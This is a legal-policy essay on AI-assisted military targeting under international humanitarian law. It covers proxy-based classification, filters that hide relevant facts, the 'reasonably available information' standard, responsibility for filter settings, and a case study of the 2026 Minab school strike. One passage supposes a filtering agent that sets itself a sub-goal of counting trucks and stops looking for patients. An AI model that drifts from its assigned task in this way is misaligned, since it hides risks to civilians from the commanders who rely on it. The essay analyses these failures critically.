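The staff then choose a **method** for deciding who belongs to the class. Soldiers might do it face to face, analysts might read files, or software might propose names for people to approve. The staff most need to know how often each method marks a civilian as a target. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software must do worse than people. But without a measured error rate, nobody can tell how many lives, if any, a slower method would save. Halving the error rate across 1,000 proposed targets would spare 100 civilians if the rate were 20%, but only five if it were 1%.

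Wolf sees the greatest need for care in the choice of features. Sometimes software can detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on proxies, which are signs that tend to go with that fact. A uniform is a strong proxy for membership of an army. According to the *+972* report, the signs in Gaza included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Each is weak alone, so a system would have to combine many of them.

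In one of Wolf's invented examples, a person who shows nine incriminating features has a 90% chance of being a lawful target. If the person also shows a tenth feature that suggests civilian status, such as being female, the chance falls to 0.1%. Losing that one fact would make an almost certain civilian look like a likely target. A proxy can also become unreliable even when the data is accurate. Once bombing has driven many families from their homes, frequent changes of address are very weak evidence that someone is a militant. A system that records each move but not the reason for it can't correct for this.

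Raising the threshold protects civilians, but the system then finds fewer lawful targets. In another of Wolf's examples, people who match the full profile are lawful targets 99% of the time, but only half of all lawful targets match it fully. If the system accepts a 90% match instead, it finds more lawful targets but also selects more civilians. A commander who sees only a list of names can't tell which threshold produced it.

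At the **classification** stage, the software applies the features and an operator confirms or rejects the result. The operator can review some of the same data to judge whether the result seems right, or can check something the software didn't use. The reported check that a target is male is an example of the latter. It is quick but catches only one kind of error. If 1,000 proposed targets included 100 civilians, 30 of them women, a perfect check would remove the 30 women but leave 70 civilian men on the list. To catch those errors, the operator would need to see the evidence for the rating and any evidence against it.

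The last requirement is **identification and location**. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform classifies and locates that person in one step. A system like the one *+972* described does this in two steps, and facts can change in between. For example, a phone may have passed to a relative. This problem is older than AI: US forces in Iraq in 2003 tracked leaders through their satellite phones, and Quéguiner notes that finding a phone doesn't necessarily mean finding its owner. Misidentification also led NATO to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the attackers mistook for a different building. *+972* gave no details of the sensors behind Where's Daddy?, so outsiders can't estimate how often the system was wrong about who had come home.

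### Expected harm has no fixed list of inputs

Even a correct alert that a militant has come home leaves out who else is there or nearby. Wolf observes that attacking people in their homes seems to maximise harm to others instead of reducing it. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) therefore requires the attackers to consider whether they could strike somewhere else or at another time. The proportionality rule then requires them to compare the remaining harm with the military advantage. For both, the commander needs facts about the family and the neighbours.

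Software can help commanders assess proportionality by estimating how many people are in a building or how far a blast will reach. Some lawyers object to turning the proportionality judgement itself into a calculation. The treaty contains no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the Red Cross's commentary leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, to be used with common sense and in good faith. In these lawyers' view, a number makes the decision look more objective than it is. Under time pressure, a commander can come to treat any attack below a numerical limit as lawful and stop asking whether it is worth the harm.

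There is still a reasonable case for using numbers. A commander who has to write down an expected death toll can compare it with the actual toll and find out whether the estimates are too low. A vague judgement is harder to check and may hide indifference to civilians. The objection therefore seems right about letting software decide what harm is excessive, but much weaker against using it to estimate parts of that harm.

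Before a filter can estimate harm, someone has to choose which kinds to count. Suppose the software estimates only deaths, and the target is next to a bakery that is empty at night. The estimate for a night strike is zero, so nothing in it would make the filter show the bakery. But the proportionality rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian objects, and if the bakery supplies bread to 10,000 people, many commanders would want to know that before deciding. Engineers could add bakeries, water pumps, pharmacies and the only bridge to a hospital to a list of things the filter must show, but the list would never be complete.

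The information needed to judge military advantage is just as open-ended. The advantage of destroying a bridge may depend on whether the enemy plans to cross it tomorrow, whether another bridge stands nearby, or whether the commander's own forces will need it next week. A filter built to protect civilians might ignore a report that the enemy has already withdrawn, because the report doesn't mention civilians. Yet the withdrawal could make the same expected civilian harm excessive, because destroying the bridge would now bring little advantage.

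## When filtered-out information still counts as available

A commander who bombs a bridge without knowing that the enemy has withdrawn has not necessarily broken the law. Courts and investigators judge the decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers developed this rule for headquarters where someone normally knew any fact the force had. That assumption is no longer safe, because a military's computers can now hold a fact for weeks without anyone seeing it.

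### The reasonable-commander standard

The rule goes back to the Hostages case, which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. One defendant, General Lothar Rendulic, had led German troops in retreat through northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him in strength, so he drove out the population and burned its houses to deny the Soviets shelter. The pursuit didn't come, and the tribunal found that the destruction had not in fact been necessary. It still acquitted him on that charge because the situation, as it appeared to him, could have led him honestly to think it was. The tribunal said a commander escapes punishment for a faulty conclusion provided he reached it "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities", which suggests that honesty alone isn't enough.

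States later wrote similar ideas into their declarations on AP I. According to the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, the UK declared that commanders must base their decisions on information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them" at the time. Under Austria's more narrowly worded declaration on Article 57, what counts is the information "actually available" at the time of the decision.

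In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. To test whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available. Under this test, an attack can be disproportionate even if the commander sincerely expected no civilian deaths.

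In the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them properly. In *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency*, Lubin (2022) fairly objects that this replaces one vague phrase with two more, "effective" and "properly". The passage still matters for filters because it makes the quality of the intelligence system part of the commander's duty, which begins before any particular strike.

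"Feasible" is also less demanding than "possible". The UK's declaration defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military, and Algeria attached a similar declaration to the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The US law-of-war manual, as Lubin summarises it, lets a commander weigh the effect on the mission, the risk to friendly forces, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time and money required. Reading all of a day's 20,000 items at ten seconds each would take one person about 56 hours. A large staff could do it, but it would rarely be practicable for a single strike. Reading the 22 results of a search around one target would take one person under four minutes.

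Feasibility therefore changes with technology. A search that once took a clerk a week may now take seconds, and a force that owns the software has a weaker excuse for skipping the search. The legal scholar Gabriella Blum, whom Lubin cites, describes a version of the precautions rule that places heavier duties on richer and more technologically advanced countries.

### How much a commander needs to know

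A commander could see every available fact and still not know enough to attack. AP I sets no required level of certainty. In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012), Geoffrey Corn argues that reviewers therefore fall back on their own instincts. His example is the trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled the town of Knin in 1995. Experts disagreed about whether his targets were lawful, and the judges wrote hundreds of pages about the shelling. But according to Corn, they never discussed how much information Gotovina had needed before attacking. The trial judges convicted him in 2011, and the appeals judges acquitted him in 2012.

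Corn, a former US Army lawyer, borrows a sliding scale from American law on police searches:

- For enemy soldiers, equipment and bases, a commander needs "reasonable suspicion", meaning some concrete fact that supports a judgement drawn from experience.
- For a building or place that the law presumes to be civilian, the commander needs "probable cause", or a fair probability that it is a military objective.
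- For a person whom the law presumes to be a civilian, it must be more likely than not that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

A hunch alone is never enough. The scale usefully requires more evidence where a mistake would do more harm, and it allows attacks on enemy forces that nobody can observe directly. But it may require too little evidence for attacks on buildings. The Red Cross's commentary on AP I, which Corn quotes, says that attackers must be "certain" that a civilian building near the front holds enemy fighters or military objects, and a fair probability is much less than certainty.

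Filtering creates a further problem for Corn's scale. Hall 3 of the depot looks like part of a military base, so reasonable suspicion would be enough, and a two-week-old record of stored ammunition probably provides it. If the screen showed the clinic, the commander would have to treat Hall 3 as a probable civilian building and look for stronger evidence. A filter that drops the clinic removes evidence against the strike and also lowers the amount of evidence the commander appears to need.

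### Two readings of "available"

No court appears to have decided whether a fact counts as available when the force's computers hold it but a software filter keeps it off the commander's screen. The wording of the declarations supports either answer. In the UK's declaration, "from all sources" suggests that information beyond the commander's screen counts, while "to them" suggests that the information must be available to the people making the decision.

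On the **narrow reading**, the available information is what reached the commander. The best argument for it is that people can act only on what they know. After a strike on a clinic, investigators know, as the commander did not, which of 19,782 hidden items mattered, and they can retrieve it in a second by typing "clinic" and "Hall 3". Almost any stored fact looks easy to find once someone knows what to search for, so counting stored facts against the commander brings back the hindsight that the Hostages tribunal ruled out.

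A force chooses what its filters show a commander, so if only displayed facts count as available, it can shrink its legal duties by tightening those filters. Corn partly addresses this problem with a principle like the criminal law's "wilful blindness". Under this principle, when decision-makers choose to ignore available information, reviewers treat them as knowing what they would have learned from it. But a commander who trusts the default settings hasn't chosen to ignore anything in particular.

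The **wide reading** counts whatever information the force held and could feasibly have brought to the commander's attention. It fits the duties to do everything feasible to verify a target and to run an effective intelligence system. It is also more even-handed. A commander who attacks an ammunition store relies on analysts' work, most of which the commander has never seen, and cites that work to show that the attack was reasonable. It would be odd to count the evidence for the strike in the analysts' files but disregard the evidence against it.

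People have lost facts this way without computers. Lubin recounts how Allied intelligence intercepted a German conversation before the bombing of the abbey at Monte Cassino in February 1944. One speaker asked whether the abbot ("Abt") was in the monastery, and the other answered that he was, with the monks. The intelligence officer mistook "Abt" for the abbreviation of a military unit and recorded only "yes". The Allies had the full intercept from the beginning, and a colonel eventually retrieved it with one request. The colonel found the mistake, but too late to stop the attack, which by Lubin's account killed 250 civilians and no Germans.

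Critics can object that the wide reading makes commanders answer for systems they didn't design. This is a serious problem if the penalty is prison, but much less of one if the state pays compensation. A second objection is that the wide reading could discourage armed forces from keeping data, since deleted data can't count against them. The duty to look for civilians limits this incentive, because a force that stopped looking would breach it, but doesn't remove it, because a failure to look is usually harder to prove than a failure to read a stored file.

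Investigators can also avoid hindsight under the wide reading if they ask about procedures instead of individual items. They should ask whether a competent headquarters, before it knew of any clinic, would have run a check that turns up letters like the charity's, rather than whether someone could have found that particular letter. With this limit, the wide reading seems the better account of the duty to take precautions, while the narrow one remains the better guide to personal guilt. A distinction in Nasu (2025) helps explain why both are useful. Armed forces apply the law during operations through training and supervision, whereas outside reviewers apply it afterwards to evaluate what happened, and the two tasks require different reasoning. A headquarters that is setting up its software can still change what the commander will see, so the narrow reading, which takes the display as given,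 is of little use to it.

### Four versions of the clinic

Suppose the commander approves a strike on Hall 3 as an ammunition store and the strike kills patients. The result under each reading depends on where the information about the clinic was lost.

| What happened to the information | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected it | Not available | Not available, but the force may have breached its duty to look |
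| It sat in an unconnected mailbox | Not available | Available if checking the mailbox was practicable |
| It scored below a threshold | Not available | Available if a lower threshold was practicable for this strike |
| The screen showed it and the commander ignored it | Available | Available |

Some information is never collected. In November 2019, an Israeli strike on a site in Deir al-Balah, in Gaza, killed eight members of a family. Lubin, relying on the newspaper Haaretz, reports that the military had listed the site as Islamic Jihad infrastructure, had not reviewed it for changes, and never checked the area for civilians. In an earlier interview, the deputy commander of an Israeli air force squadron had said that staff should re-check targets every few months because a weapons store could become a kindergarten.

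Even a check every 90 days would often miss a clinic that opened two weeks ago, since the chance that a check fell within those two weeks is about 16%. The force would need to look again shortly before the strike, and whether that was feasible depends on whether it had a drone to spare and time to wait. But the commander could have known how old the last check was. That information counts as available on either reading, and it may be enough to make a reasonable commander ask for another look.

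In real strikes, relevant information has been held in an unconnected system. In March 2017, US aircraft bombed a mosque complex near al-Jinah, Syria, and killed 38 people. Some members of the intelligence team knew the complex was religious, but that information reached neither the no-strike list nor the official who approved the attack. According to Lubin, a general called the error preventable, and US Central Command found procedural errors but concluded that the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission of inquiry disagreed. The finding that the strike was lawful is easier to defend on the narrow reading of "available" than on the wide one.

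The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a more complicated example. None of the databases used to verify the target had the embassy's correct location. The US European Command checked the target's coordinates against information that analysts at the US mapping agency had entered, which made the process circular. The CIA's director later said that nobody had consulted people at the CIA and the Pentagon who knew Belgrade intimately. The committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor thought that neither the aircrew nor the senior leaders should bear criminal responsibility, because others had given them wrong information.

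In the depot example, the charity's letter about twenty beds is in the liaison office's mailbox. Aid organisations write to that office so that the military will know where they are, and it is hard to argue that nobody could practicably have read its mail before a strike planned over several days. The argument that the information was available would be much weaker if the only trace of the clinic were a lease in a land registry that an intelligence agency had copied in bulk and never translated.

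The classifier gave the label "stretcher" a score of 0.35 and discarded it because the threshold was 0.6. Suppose the staff could have lowered the threshold to 0.3 for footage taken near proposed targets, and this would have added 20 false labels per target. At ten seconds each, an operator would need a little over three minutes to check them. Checking them seems practicable for a planned strike, but perhaps not for a strike supporting troops under fire.

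The headquarters might answer that it handles 5,000 targets a day, so reading the extra labels would take 278 hours a day, or 35 people working eight-hour shifts. "Feasible" is ambiguous here because it depends on the circumstances at the time, which include the pace of operations, and the force partly chooses that pace. If any self-imposed pace could make a check infeasible, a force could escape the duty to verify by approving more targets. It would be more sensible to excuse haste that the enemy or a real emergency imposes, and to ask the force why its other strikes couldn't wait the three minutes or so it takes to read each target's labels.

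The filter removed a reason for doubt when it hid the stretcher label. The label wouldn't have proved that Hall 3 was a clinic, since two people could have been carrying an injured ammunition worker. Investigators would have to ask what reasonable staff would have done on seeing the label. Such staff would probably have watched the building for longer or opened the satellite image.

They might also struggle to prove that the score existed, because the depot's software keeps no record of rejected labels. Lubin reports that when the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled in 2004 on Eritrea's air attacks on the Ethiopian town of Mekele, it drew conclusions against Eritrea after Eritrea refused to disclose information that it had or could have obtained. If a tribunal treated missing filter logs the same way, armed forces would have a reason to keep such logs.

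If the screen shows the word "clinic" and the commander approves the strike anyway, the fact counts as available under both readings. It is harder to decide what counts as "shown". In the depot case, the charity's name is still in the merged record, but only as an alias deep inside it.

A ruling on a related question, when superiors are answerable for their subordinates' crimes, supports counting it. In the Čelebići case (2001), the ICTY's appeals judges held that information about such crimes only had to be available to the superior, even if the superior had not read it. By analogy, the alias would count if a normal check before a strike includes opening the target's record.

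Displaying an item 1,900th on a list of 2,018 should not by itself make a commander responsible for knowing it. If it did, a designer could shift the blame for every omission to the commander by displaying everything. The Galić judges' phrase "reasonable use" limits this responsibility, because what is reasonable depends on what a competent officer would have read in the time available.

### Who answers for the omission

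Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Victims don't have to show that any particular officer had a guilty mind. It hardly matters for state responsibility whether a fact was lost in an analyst's inbox or filtered out by a software default.

Claimants must show that the state broke a rule, and that can depend on which information counts as available. If the only test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information on the screen, a strike based on bad information may break no rule, and the state then owes nothing. The US manual says that poor military judgement, such as a mistake or accident that kills civilians, isn't by itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. After the Belgrade strike, the United States paid $28 million to China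 and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed, but Lubin notes that payments to victims are usually voluntary and create no precedent.

Lubin would fill the gap by extending Article 57 to the agencies that produce intelligence. A state would owe compensation if its agencies fell below the standard of a "reasonable intelligence agency". Investigators would examine how the agency verified its conclusions, including whether it relied on a single source and whether anyone argued the opposite case. They would also check whether its records let others reconstruct the decision. Both inquiries apply easily to software. An agency that never tested what its filter leaves out, or kept no log of it, would have trouble showing that it acted reasonably.

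This proposal would change how states read the treaty, and states that benefit from the present vagueness have little reason to accept it. They can also argue that disclosure would expose their sources. Lubin replies that many agencies already follow these practices voluntarily, and that it is possible to explain what went wrong while keeping some information secret. He suggests starting with guidelines and codes of conduct, which don't require a new treaty.

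A commander's criminal guilt is much harder to establish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked that state of mind. A commander who carelessly but honestly believed that Hall 3 held only ammunition didn't intend to attack a clinic, and the court would probably acquit. The ICTY's judges also accepted recklessness as a basis for guilt, although Corn questions whether they were right.

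Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The phrase "should have known" seems to describe this commander, but the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the analyst, the operator and the pilot all believed that Hall 3 was an ammunition store, none of them intended to attack a clinic either, so there was probably no crime for the commander to discover.

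A filter could still contribute to a conviction. A commander who ordered the staff to raise a threshold to stop hearing about clinics could hardly claim honest ignorance. The case is harder when the commander knows only the filter's error rate. Suppose testers report that it misses 30% of clinics, and that 1% of 1,000 approved targets contain one. The commander can expect about three strikes to hit an undetected clinic, but the chance for any single strike is 0.3%, which is far too low to count as knowledge and probably too low for recklessness. Continuing to use the filter without repairing it may be the worse decision, but no international crime clearly covers that. National military law sometimes does. In the United States, for example, a service member can face punishment for neglect of duty.

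Commanders may not control the filter. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, imagines a commander with ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. It concludes that the reasonable-commander test still applies, but that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what the test requires when a commander can't fully audit the recommendation. It proposes that the operator read out the model's name, confidence score and data sources, and that a legal officer then ask whether the evidence shows a lawful target independently of the AI. These steps would help, but the commander still couldn't tell from the confidence score what the system had left out.

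**The people who set the filter.** Someone chose the 0.6 threshold and the rule that merged the charity's record into the military one. The duties in Article 57(2)(a) bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and lawyers disagree about who these people are. Lubin quotes Robert Kolb, who includes all military personnel with effective power to influence the decision or its execution. A. P. V. Rogers includes everyone from planners in the defence ministry to the tank commander. When Switzerland ratified AP I, it declared that the duties bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, but it withdrew this reservation in 2005. The argument for such a limit is that junior officers have too little information to carry out the duties. Lubin thinks even the broadest interpretation wouldn't cover a civilian agency that collected information months before anyone planned an attack.

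The best test may be how closely a setting relates to a particular attack. A targeting officer who chooses a 50-metre search radius for tonight's strike on Hall 3 is planning an attack in the ordinary sense, but a contractor's engineer who chose a default setting of 0.6 two years earlier, for software also used to count trucks, is not. A data officer who applies that default to every target in a campaign falls between the two. Kolb's definition would probably include the data officer, while the Swiss definition probably would not.

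Article 57(1) of the treaty partly avoids this dispute because it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations and doesn't limit the duty to those who plan or decide on attacks. A state could breach it by fielding a filter that nobody had tested on hospitals, even if no individual who worked on the filter had planned an attack. The state would still have this duty if it hired a contractor, since its own officials choose to buy and use the software.

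Filtering agents make it harder to find an individual who is responsible. If an agent sets itself the sub-goal of counting trucks and stops looking for patients, no engineer or officer chose that sub-goal. The people closest to the choice are those who wrote the agent's instructions and those who approved it for targeting. Their responsibility would depend largely on whether they could have foreseen such a sub-goal and whether anyone had tested for it.

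## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The US military had recorded the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. One of its analysts had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the people who chose the target never received the note. The strike is the best-documented case of an armed force carrying out an attack when it already held information that should have stopped it.

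Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials describing a Pentagon investigation that nobody outside government has seen. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. Investigators submitted their work in April, according to *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times. In September the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

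### From naval compound to target list

The school stood on land that had belonged to the IRGC base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance, Straight Arrow News reports. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis for Just Security, adds that in those years the site lost its watchtowers and gained three entrances for the public, markings for a sports pitch on its asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* dates the last of the walls and entrances to about 2017. The school also had an online presence for years and appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Semafor.

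The analyst recorded the changes in 2019. Other people reviewed the same building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the targeting database.

In the last days of February 2026, US planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, still under its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's March CNN report on the preliminary findings, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

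The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when between 170 and 264 pupils were at school. Orenstein counts three missiles and the Los Angeles Times two. According to Orenstein, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first hit and phoned their parents to collect them, and then the second missile hit that room.

Nobody has published a final death toll, and the available counts differ:

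- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Aydogan (2026), writing for Turkey's Anadolu news agency. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story, instead gives 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed.
- The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, put the toll at 175 or more in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).
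- Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children.
- A UN fact-finding mission gave more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports.

### A remark in an unconnected tool

The analyst wrote the remark in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database from which US forces develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it had "long-standing deficiencies". A more automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Both systems now run side by side, but the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine still treats MIDB as the authoritative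 source, according to the Los Angeles Times. At least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically had no connection to MIDB.

MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists. If nobody had entered the school in MIDB, checking the target against the no-strike list would have found no conflict, because the same gap would have affected both. The checks before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were circular in much the same way.

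Connecting the tools would have helped, but it may not have been enough, because the later reviewers presumably had pictures of the building and still left its classification unchanged at each review. Old imagery doesn't fully explain why the classification stayed the same. Targeting staff reportedly used images that hadn't been updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. The walls and entrances had been there for two years by then, and a commercial image from 2018 already shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. Unless the military's pictures were much worse, they showed a place that didn't look like a naval facility. The label was apparently older than the pictures, since CNN's sources said that much of the data behind the opening strikes, including the data on the IRGC site, went back more than ten years.

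Updating old target records is slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence staff set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. The US could not have done the same for Iran in the last week of February, but it had been compiling its Iranian target list for decades and had plenty of time to update it before the war.

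### Warnings that commanders overrode

According to Aydogan, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that some Iranian records needed re-verification, and that senior commanders set them aside. These warnings, unlike the analyst's remark, did appear on screen. "It was obviously old info," one of the three said. Two of them said the commanders acted out of "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

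The alerts showed that a record was old, but not that the building had become a school. Commanders who saw them on many records may well have learned to ignore them. That makes the decision easier to understand, but it is a weak defence, because an alert about an old record is meant to prompt another check. Checking a fixed building with a visible playground might have taken minutes.

Analysts had reportedly updated information on mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until last. This order makes sense for hitting the enemy, since a missile launcher may be gone in an hour and a building will still be there. But it protects civilians poorly, because a building may have become a school or clinic since it was last reviewed.

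US doctrine has a procedure for such doubts, called target vetting, which covers any new imagery and any disagreement about what the target is. Vetting is optional, though one former senior intelligence official called skipping it for the opening day of a campaign "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets in the run-up to the war, but the investigation has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedure properly.

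The target should also have had a final human review. Semafor reports that reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they send the target for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. It isn't publicly known whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. The order seems backwards, since the software that is best at spotting changes runs only after a person has noticed an anomaly.

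### A check that staff assumed Maven was making

Officials involved in the investigation said some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but they couldn't explain where this expectation came from. The Los Angeles Times quoted Palantir as saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, and added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says.

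This automation bias is worse than having no check at all. A targeting officer who knows that nobody has checked a record's age may check it, but one who thinks the software has done so will take the lack of a warning to mean the record is current. On Maven's display, a Revolutionary Guard facility confirmed last week could look the same as one nobody had examined since the fence went up.

Some staff were reportedly waiting for a warning while commanders were overriding warnings, but the two reports probably describe different people or different software. CNN's sources placed the alerts in the target-development platform and in records from MIDB and MARS, while the officials who described overreliance were talking about Maven. If the alerts didn't carry over to Maven, anyone working only in Maven would have seen an old record without its warning. No public account establishes whether they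 did, and an answer would be one of the more useful things the Pentagon could include in its report.

### The reviewers who weren't there

After the Kabul strike of August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. They mapped where civilians were, estimated how many might be near a target and worked out less dangerous ways to strike it. About 200 people once did this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The command later refilled a few positions to help with the Iran campaign, according to Straight Arrow News's summary of ProPublica's reporting.

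Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this was because of the cuts and a separate decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. Such a review was never mandatory, but it had become routine.

The officials don't know whether a review would have caught the error. There is reason to think it had a fair chance, because mapping civilian life around a target means consulting the kind of public sources in which the school appeared. But staffing was a constraint. If each review took one hour, a team of ten could check 1,000 targets in about two and a half working weeks, while one person would need half a year. So the old team could have covered the list if planners had brought it in early, but the remaining adviser could not have done so under any arrangement.

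### How far AI was to blame

In March, three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Semafor that humans were at fault. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also said the Pentagon's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine known buildings. They thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, and that a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search might have prevented it.

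By September, officials directly involved in the investigation were saying that some personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They said staff had used the system to cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They listed this as one cause among several, alongside the old data, the rush and the staffing cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

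These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People labelled the site a naval base, which was correct at the time, and nobody with knowledge of the case has claimed that an AI system applied the label. The dispute is about what happened once the label was out of date. Orenstein suggests that if Maven took in old target codes without verification, it may have "laundered" the mistake into the strike package with a false air of analytical confidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI can amplify existing failures.

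Without Maven, the record would still have been wrong, the analyst's remark would still have been in another tool, and the civilian-harm team would still have been gone. The strike could easily have happened anyway, as the Belgrade bombing did. But a staff that needed hours to assemble each list might not have been able to prepare 1,000 targets for one day, and might have postponed striking an unverified building or opened the picture of it. AI therefore probably raised the risk mainly through speed and false reassurance. How much it raised the risk is a guess, because every source is either anonymous or has something to protect, and nobody has published the system's logs.

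Semafor's sources are probably right that AI could have caught the error. But that doesn't help defend the system as the US used it, because nobody had assigned the software to catch such errors.

### What the UN mission and the lawyers concluded

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the US had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. It applied a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. It found no evidence of military use at the school. Its experts ruled out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base next door, and they believed the school building was the intended point of impact.

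The mission also called the strike a war crime. It said the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. According to the mission, the US attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which made the attack reckless and therefore indiscriminate. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission isn't a court, though prosecutors could use its work.

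The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, reports that the mission found the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. US officials have instead described a building taken from an old target list. Both accounts could be true if a new tip moved an old target up the list. In that case, someone was looking at current information about the site shortly before the strike, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

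The finding on verification is the stronger of the mission's two conclusions. Orenstein reached much the same view in March, before the reports of overridden warnings. The target was a fixed installation, US forces could observe the area, and the building's conversion was visible in unclassified images. Using years-old data in those conditions is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

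The best argument for haste is that surprise in the opening hours of a war can save the attacker's soldiers and may shorten the fighting. That could justify striking missile launchers and headquarters quickly. It is a much weaker reason to rush a strike on one building among more than 1,000 targets, because the building would still have been standing the next day and the US had helped choose when the war began.

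The choice between the two readings of "available" information matters less at Minab than one might expect, because the alerts were on the screen and count against the commanders on either reading. A reasonable commander who saw an alert would have asked for a current image, which would have shown the school. The 2019 remark counts against the commanders only on the wide reading, which includes whatever the force held and could practicably have retrieved.

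Orenstein also explains why legal review didn't help. A military lawyer who received only the old classification would have found nothing wrong with the target. The failure probably happened earlier, in target development, when targeting officers are supposed to follow US doctrine by examining all sources of intelligence and not simply accepting an inherited classification code.

It is more doubtful that anyone committed a crime. Orenstein argues that a mistake caused by outdated database entries falls well short of the intent and knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. On this analysis, the doctrine of command responsibility also fits poorly unless someone had specifically warned commanders of the misclassification. The alerts that CNN later reported were not quite such a warning, because they concerned the age of records in general, but they make the mission's charge of recklessness more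 plausible than it would have looked in March. The main question is whether knowing that many records are old amounts to knowing of a "substantial risk" at this particular building.

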